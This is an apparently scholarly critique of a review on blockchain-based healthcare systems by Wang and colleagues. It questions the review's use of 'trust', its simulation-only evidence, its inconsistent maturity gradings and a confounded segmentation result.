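In the review, "trust" sometimes refers to how a system is built, and a design has "decentralized trust" if no single party controls it. In other places, it refers to a number that software calculates, such as the reputation scores in the scheme by Kang and colleagues. Both uses are valid, but a system can have several operators and a reputation score without having the confidence of doctors or patients.

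Wang and colleagues write that a remote medicine system by Gupta and colleagues "enhanced trust between patients and providers" by letting patients control access to their data through smart contracts. A few sentences later, they note that its designers had tested it only in simulations. Those simulations involved no patients or providers, so they could not show whether trust had changed. Wang and colleagues also make a general claim about trust between participants, which they support with research on wireless networks and then extend to health care.

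The table of 23 studies does not fill the gap. Wang and colleagues place seven at the lowest level of maturity, ten at the prototype level and six at the highest level they use, "preclinical", which generally means that the researchers tested a model on existing patient data. Such tests can show how well the model predicts a disease, but not who people think should manage the ledger.

The gradings are also somewhat inconsistent. In the text, a system for remote surgery has the strongest evidence among its competitors, with systematic results from simulations, but the table places it at the lowest level, as a "conceptual framework". The text also describes another study as a direct test on wearable medical devices, while the table lists it as a simulation with a public dataset of human movements. Anyone who wants to know what a study tested should therefore check the original paper.

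Some of the reported improvements have the same problem as the Swarm Learning trials. One framework with a permissioned blockchain outlined brain tumours on scans about 2% better, by a standard measure of overlap. But it also gave more weight to better updates when it combined them, and that alone could explain the gain.

Wang and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion. They warn that many studies are small or theoretical, that researchers may report only favourable results, and that claims of clinical readiness are premature. They also note that the studies did not measure "ongoing participation rates". These rates would be useful evidence of willingness to take part, and a consortium could collect them without a survey by recording how many hospitals it invited, how many joined and how many were still sending updates a year later. To learn whether the ledger made a difference,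 it would need the same figures from a similar consortium without one.
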